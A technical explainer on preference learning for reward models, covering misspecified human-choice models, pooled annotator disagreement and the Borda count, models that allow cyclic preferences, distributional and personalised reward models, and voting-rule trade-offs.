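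A position effect becomes part of the noise if the program randomises the order of the options. If one response always appears in the favoured position, the advantage inflates that response's estimated reward. A shared reaction to wording is also not random noise, since asking more people would reproduce it.

For cycles, *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives an exact condition. A single score per item can represent the preferences only if the gaps sum to zero around every triangle:

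gap(A, B) + gap(B, C) + gap(C, A) = 0

When the log-odds gaps between items don't add up, they split into a linear part that scores can represent and a cyclic part that they can't. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 90 percent of the time, as with B-Pref's mistake teacher. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the gaps are 2.2, 2.2 and −2.2. They sum to 2.2, so each has a cyclic part of 0.73. The linear part alone would give probabilities of 81 percent for A over B, 81 percent for B over C and 95 percent for A over C, instead of 90 percent for each. Preferences can therefore have a cyclic part even when the majority choices form a perfect ranking, so counting cycles among those choices would not reveal it.

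## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

Bayes' rule only compares reward functions with one another, so some of them gain weight even if none describes the person well. As answers accumulate, the posterior narrows around the reward function r that minimises

average over the pairs asked of KL( true choice probabilities ‖ choice probabilities under r )

If the preference likelihood is correct, this minimum is zero and r is the person's own reward function. If the likelihood is wrong, r is the reward function that best fits the person's answers under that likelihood, and it may rank the options differently than the person does. The posterior narrows about as fast in both cases because its width depends mostly on the number of answers.

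Suppose A's reward is 0.1 lower than B's, but the program always shows A in a favourable position that adds 0.17 to its apparent reward. This is about the effect *PRISM-X* measured for the last of four positions. A Bradley–Terry model that ignores position converges on a gap of 0.07 in A's favour. With typical answers and a flat prior, the posterior probability that A is better is 64 percent after 100 answers, 87 percent after 1,000 and 99.98 percent after 10,000. By then the epistemic uncertainty is almost zero, so active querying would stop selecting this pair and an uncertainty penalty would not lower A's reward. Checking the model's fit wouldn't reveal the error, because one adjustable gap can match any win rate for a single pair.

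### Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

A program could try to learn both the likelihood and the reward function from the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone is not enough to determine both. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even if the program knows what the person would do in every situation.

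When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are close to the simplest possible. In the first, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits. In the second, the person is perfectly rational and wants exactly what they do at each moment. In the third, the person wants the opposite of what they do and always picks the worst action. A short program can construct each one from any other explanation of the same behaviour, so none can be much more complex than the simplest.

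They argue that a sensible explanation is longer because it must specify many details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This claim is a conjecture, and the whole argument assumes a programming language in which certain basic operations are short.

Another of their results applies directly to comparisons. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. Suppose the probability of choosing A is

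1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

Changing the signs of both β and r gives the same probability, so the answers can't show whether a person usually picks what they want or what they don't want. Preference learning avoids this by assuming that β is positive. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and note that people must share some such assumptions, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

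### How much harm a small error can do

No likelihood describes people perfectly, so it matters whether a slightly wrong one gives only a slightly wrong reward function. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result for learning from demonstrations. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and estimated weights.

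The discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any assumed model, a person could behave arbitrarily close to the model in every situation and still produce a squared reward error more than half its largest possible value. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. This hardly affects the divergence between the person and the model, but the reward estimate depends entirely on those actions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because they might often steer at exactly 12.3 degrees but almost never at 12.2.

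The encouraging result is a bound:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The constant c measures how sharply the log probability of an action curves as the reward weights change. For a single gap in the Bradley–Terry model, c is the smallest possible value of p(1 − p). The factor 2/c is therefore about 19 if gaps cannot exceed 2, but about 300 if they can reach 5. The bound does not guarantee the right order for near-ties. In the position-effect example, a divergence of only 0.004 was enough to reverse A and B, although the person would lose little from this mistake.

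The bound requires c > 0, and Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where this fails. However, in their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, small errors in the model of the person did not produce large reward errors. This held for several simulated biases and for one bias derived from real human demonstrations.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in the assumed model of the person do no harm when data are unlimited. They studied the standard model for noisy demonstrations, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β · value) and the value includes future rewards. Only an error in β is guaranteed to preserve the full ranking of behaviours. If the program only needs to find the best behaviour, it is enough that the person takes the best action most often and every other action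 sometimes. If the model instead assumes that people never make mistakes, no error in it is harmless.

Assuming the wrong noise level is also harmless in the Bradley–Terry model with unlimited data, because it scales every reward gap by the same factor. With few answers, however, it makes the posterior too confident or too cautious. In the cup example, one answer of "slow" raised the probability that the person prefers slow to 88 percent. If the person were twice as noisy as assumed, the probability should be only 73 percent.

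Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticise the distance that Hong and colleagues used to compare reward functions. It can place r and 10r far apart although they rank everything identically, and it places 0.01r and −0.01r close together although they rank everything in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate instead remove the parts of each reward function that cannot affect the ranking of behaviours, rescale the rest to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. This measure is 0 when the rankings are identical and 1 when the rescaled functions are exact opposites.

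By this measure, the results are much worse. If behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, as it does in the standard noisy models, even a tiny error in the observed behaviour can produce a distance arbitrarily close to 1. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount rate, which sets how much less a person values later rewards, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, where 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees between the two functions. The same is true of a small error about how actions lead to outcomes.

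The two papers differ mainly on people whose behaviour is almost random. Someone with a reward gap of 0.01 picks A 50.25 percent of the time, and someone with a gap of −0.01 picks it 49.75 percent of the time. Confusing these two people is a tiny error under Hong and colleagues' distance but a complete reversal under Skalse and Abate's. Neither distance is right in every case, because choices reveal only the ratio of reward to noise. The confusion is harmless if the two people hardly care about the outcome, but it could be serious if they care a great deal and choose very erratically.

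Systematic errors are less of a problem when the program's model of the person includes them. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people with several kinds of bias and compares a program that models the bias correctly with one that always assumes a noisily rational person. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the differences between the biases did. In one case, a person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward without noticing a larger one farther away. The program that assumes the person plans further ahead infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the larger one.

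### How pooled answers can put the wrong option first

A model of one person can also be wrong because the answers come from several people. Suppose 60 percent of people rank three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. Nobody makes a mistake, and the program collects equal numbers of answers about each pair. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 0.31 and −1.24.

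| Comparison | Observed | Bradley–Terry fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A beats each rival 60–40, but the fit ranks B first. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins must add up to its observed wins. A's predicted win rates are 42 percent against B and 78 percent against C, which have the same sum as the observed 60 and 60. An option with a higher reward also has a higher predicted chance of beating any given rival, so the rewards must rank the options by average win rate, which is 70 percent for B, 60 for A and 20 for C. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each candidate a point for every rival ranked below it.

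After 100 answers about each pair, the posterior probability that B is better than A is about 96 percent, and after 1,000 it is practically 100 percent. This time the data do show a problem, because the model predicts that A will beat B only 42 percent of the time. A project with only one label per pair could not detect this.

The result also depends on which pairs the program presents. The same fit ranks A first if the program presents A and B together more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, or if it never presents C. Active querying can therefore change which option wins when the likelihood is wrong, whereas with a correct likelihood it changes only how fast the program reaches the same answer.

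### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves the link with the Borda count for any finite set of options when pairs are chosen uniformly. The paper uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an answer but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the instruction the annotator was following or a momentary error. Thurstone's random impressions are therefore a special case of hidden context.

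If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every option, the fitted rewards still rank the options by average reward, except under some unusual distributions. If it affects some options more than others, the fitted ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward.

One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers the reward by 1 unit for the 80 percent of users with high incomes and raises it by 20 units for the other 20 percent. The average reward then rises by 3.2 units, but 80 percent of users still prefer answers without the information.

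Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data, because each answer shows which option someone prefers but not how strongly. They also describe how the Borda count replaces each person's reward for an option with the share of all options that this person likes less, then averages these shares. Very strong likes and dislikes therefore count for less than in an average of the rewards. This hurts the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that giving the most weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

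The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with three options, if slightly more than a third of the people who rank them A, B, C pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls below A's 60 percent, so A comes first.

### Learning how reliable each person is

The simplest repair gives each annotator an accuracy. If person k has accuracy η, the model predicts that they pick A with probability

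η · P(A preferred) + (1 − η) · (1 − P(A preferred))

where P comes from a shared reward function. Answers from someone with η = 0.5 have no effect, so the method can ignore people who click at random. It adds only one number per person, but each person must answer enough questions to estimate that number.

This works when people share the same preferences and differ only in how carefully they answer. In the mixed group, it would put A first for a bad reason. The best fit takes the majority's ranking as the truth and gives the minority an accuracy of one third, since they agree with the majority only about B and C. Because this accuracy is below one half, the model treats the minority's answers as evidence for the opposite preferences. Simpson and Gurevych (2019), in *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds*, criticise such methods for treating differences of opinion as labelling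 errors.

### A consensus with personal deviations

Simpson and Gurevych instead give each person a separate reward function and link these functions, so that one person's answers help predict another's. The reward of option x for person u is

f(x, u) = t(x) + Σ v(x) · w(u)

The function t is the consensus. Each v is a pattern of taste, such as a ranking of science-fiction novels, and w(u) is how strongly person u shares it. All these functions have Gaussian process priors, so the model can make predictions for new options and new people from their features. The likelihood is the probit model that Chu and Ghahramani used.

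An earlier method of this kind needed more memory as the number of people and comparisons grew. Simpson and Gurevych fit their model with a variational method that uses a small random sample of the data at each step, so the memory and time per step stay fixed. Their method was competitive with earlier methods on a recommendation task, and it beat the previous best method on a dataset in which thousands of people judged which of two arguments was more convincing. Modelling individuals and the consensus together improved predictions of both, compared with modelling each alone.

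Only the prior determines how the model divides rewards between consensus and personal taste, because adding c times v to t and subtracting c from everyone's w leaves every prediction unchanged. In the mixed group, suppose each person's first, second and third choices have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the personal weights average zero, the consensus rewards are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, so the consensus still puts B first even though the model now describes both groups correctly.

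### Gaussian processes that allow cycles

Some answers don't fit any single reward function, even when they all come from one person. Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, put the Gaussian process on pairs of options instead. Its value g(x, y) is the strength of the preference for x over y, and the only requirement is that g(y, x) = −g(x, y). Their kernel replaces the sums in the standard preference kernel with products:

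k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = k(x, x′) · k(y, y′) − k(x, y′) · k(y, x′)

For the three cup speeds, this gives the sum g(A, B) + g(B, C) + g(C, A) a prior variance of about 1, so cycles are possible before any data are collected. In the standard model, the sum is always zero. With a suitable base kernel, the model that allows cycles can approximate any bounded continuous preference function.

This flexibility makes each answer less informative about other pairs. If three options are completely unrelated, the answers "A over B" and "B over C" leave the forecast for A against C at 50–50, while the standard model would predict that A wins. Benavoli and Azzimonti likewise note that models of pairs need a lot of data to learn that preferences are transitive.

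Chau and colleagues report that their model predicts better than the standard model on all their real-world datasets. This doesn't show that individuals have cyclic preferences, because pooled answers can form a cycle even when every person has a consistent ranking. Their model also gives no single reward for a reinforcement-learning program to maximise. Scoring each option by its average predicted win rate would provide one, but that score is again the Borda count.

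A person's answers may also be inconsistent because they have several conflicting goals. *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) repeats one of Chau and colleagues' simulations, in which the hidden types of the two options determine which of several reward functions the person uses. It adds a version in which one option counts as better only if it wins on all the relevant criteria. Such a model can represent a person who has no preference between two options because each is better in a different way.

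### A distribution of rewards for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts how much the reward of each response varies with the hidden context. One version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²) )

A second version predicts a probability for each of several possible reward levels. The spread is aleatoric, not epistemic.

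In the mixed group, the first version can match all three win rates almost exactly. It does so with a standard deviation of 1 for A and tiny ones for B and C. A's mean is 0.25 above B's, which is just above C's. A now has the highest mean, but a program that ranks options by a low quantile of their rewards would choose B, because A's reward varies so much between people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They hid which instruction applied to each pair. The first version estimated that the responses themselves explained 0.89 of the reward variation in the helpfulness data, 0.77 in the harmlessness data and only 0.53 in the two combined, so the measure detected the missing information.

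They also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which response to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed about helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, helpfulness data | 52.4% | 72.6% |
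| Standard, harmlessness data | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over levels, both, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution over levels, both, ranked by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The gain comes from the cautious ranking, since the distributional model does worse than the standard one when both rank by the mean. With the mean-and-variance version, ranking cautiously reduced harmful choices from 30.5 to 20.3 percent but lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2 points. These experiments tested only the reward models' rankings, not chatbots trained with those models. If a project has recorded which instruction applied to each pair, it can train two reward models and decide openly how to combine them.

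### User types and examples in the prompt

A program that serves people individually can try to infer what type of user each person is. In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning, in which one network takes a few of a user's comparisons and outputs a distribution over the user's hidden type. The reward model takes the type as an additional input. Their experiments used simulated users with conflicting preferences.

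Suppose the mixed group's two rankings are the only types, and people now make mistakes 10 percent of the time. Before answering any questions, a new user has a 60 percent chance of belonging to the majority. One answer of "A over B" raises this to 93 percent. A question about B and C would reveal nothing about the user's type, because both types prefer B to C. The method needs several answers from the same person, both in training and in use, so it cannot learn from datasets that don't record who answered. Its predictions can also be wrong for a person whose preferences resemble none of the types in the training data.

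The model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* takes example comparisons as input. For each new pair of responses, it outputs a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities, for the chance that the first response is preferred. The mean is the Bradley–Terry probability, and a separate score sets how concentrated the distribution is. Training rewards the model for predicting the preferred response and penalises it for moving away from a uniform distribution. This penalty weakens as the number of examples grows.

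The model's average accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5 percent with one example to 70.8 percent with 64. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model that used none of these examples scored 70.2 percent, so the main benefit is being able to change preferences without retraining. The model followed deliberately reversed examples with up to 89 percent accuracy, which means a user could also steer it towards harmful responses.

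To test mixed preferences, the researchers reversed a share of the examples and checked whether the model followed the reversed preference on the same share of new pairs. The average difference between the two shares was 9.9 percentage points with 8 examples and 7.6 with 64. Matching the shares is an odd target for a mixed group, because if 30 percent of people hold the reversed preference on every pair, a good model should give that preference a 30 percent probability on each pair and choose the majority's preference every time.

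The stated confidence should also be read with caution, because a narrow distribution may partly reflect the training schedule. The paper proves that, for a pair fitted by itself, the best concentration is 2 + N/λ, where N is the number of examples and λ is a constant the designer chooses. With λ = 0.1, this is 82 for 8 examples and 642 for 64, whether or not the examples agree with one another. The penalty is still useful. Removing it raised the average error on a similar test with 32 examples from 10 to 25 percentage points.

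### Whether to average, represent or vote

These repairs can describe disagreement, but a developer must still decide what to do about it. The choice matters even in the mixed group, where everyone's preferences are known and consistent:

| Rule | Winner | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority in each pair | A | Beats both rivals 60–40 |
| Average win rate | B | 70%, against 60% for A |
| Fewest last places | B | Nobody ranks it last |
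| Highest average reward | A or B | Depends on how strongly people feel |
| A separate choice for each person | A for 60%, B for 40% | Requires knowing who is asking |

For average reward, A beats B only if the minority's gap between the two is less than 1.5 times the majority's.

One practical argument for averaging is that a single model often has to give everyone the same answer. Averaging also works well when disagreement is mostly random error, and the Borda count tends to favour options that many people find acceptable. Critics object that ordinary RLHF applies this rule without anyone choosing it, and that the outcome depends on which responses happened to be in the dataset.

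Some researchers want to model disagreement between annotators instead of averaging it away, so that a system can adapt to the user or avoid contested responses. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers should first check whether the answers express preferences at all. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both may answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the difference. A personalised reward model would represent this as a difference in values, when the remedy is a clearer question. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference, but they are concerned that the usual models cannot distinguish this person from someone with no opinion or someone reacting to the wording.

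An explicit voting rule would make the value judgment visible and open to challenge, but it would not remove the incentive to lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for picking one winner from three or more options can sometimes reward a false ranking, unless one person decides everything or only two of the options can ever win. Majority comparisons can also form a cycle, which leaves no winner. Voting rules are also designed for a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can write an unlimited number of responses. Voting is therefore easier to apply to a short list of policies, such as when a chatbot should refuse a medical question, than to individual responses.
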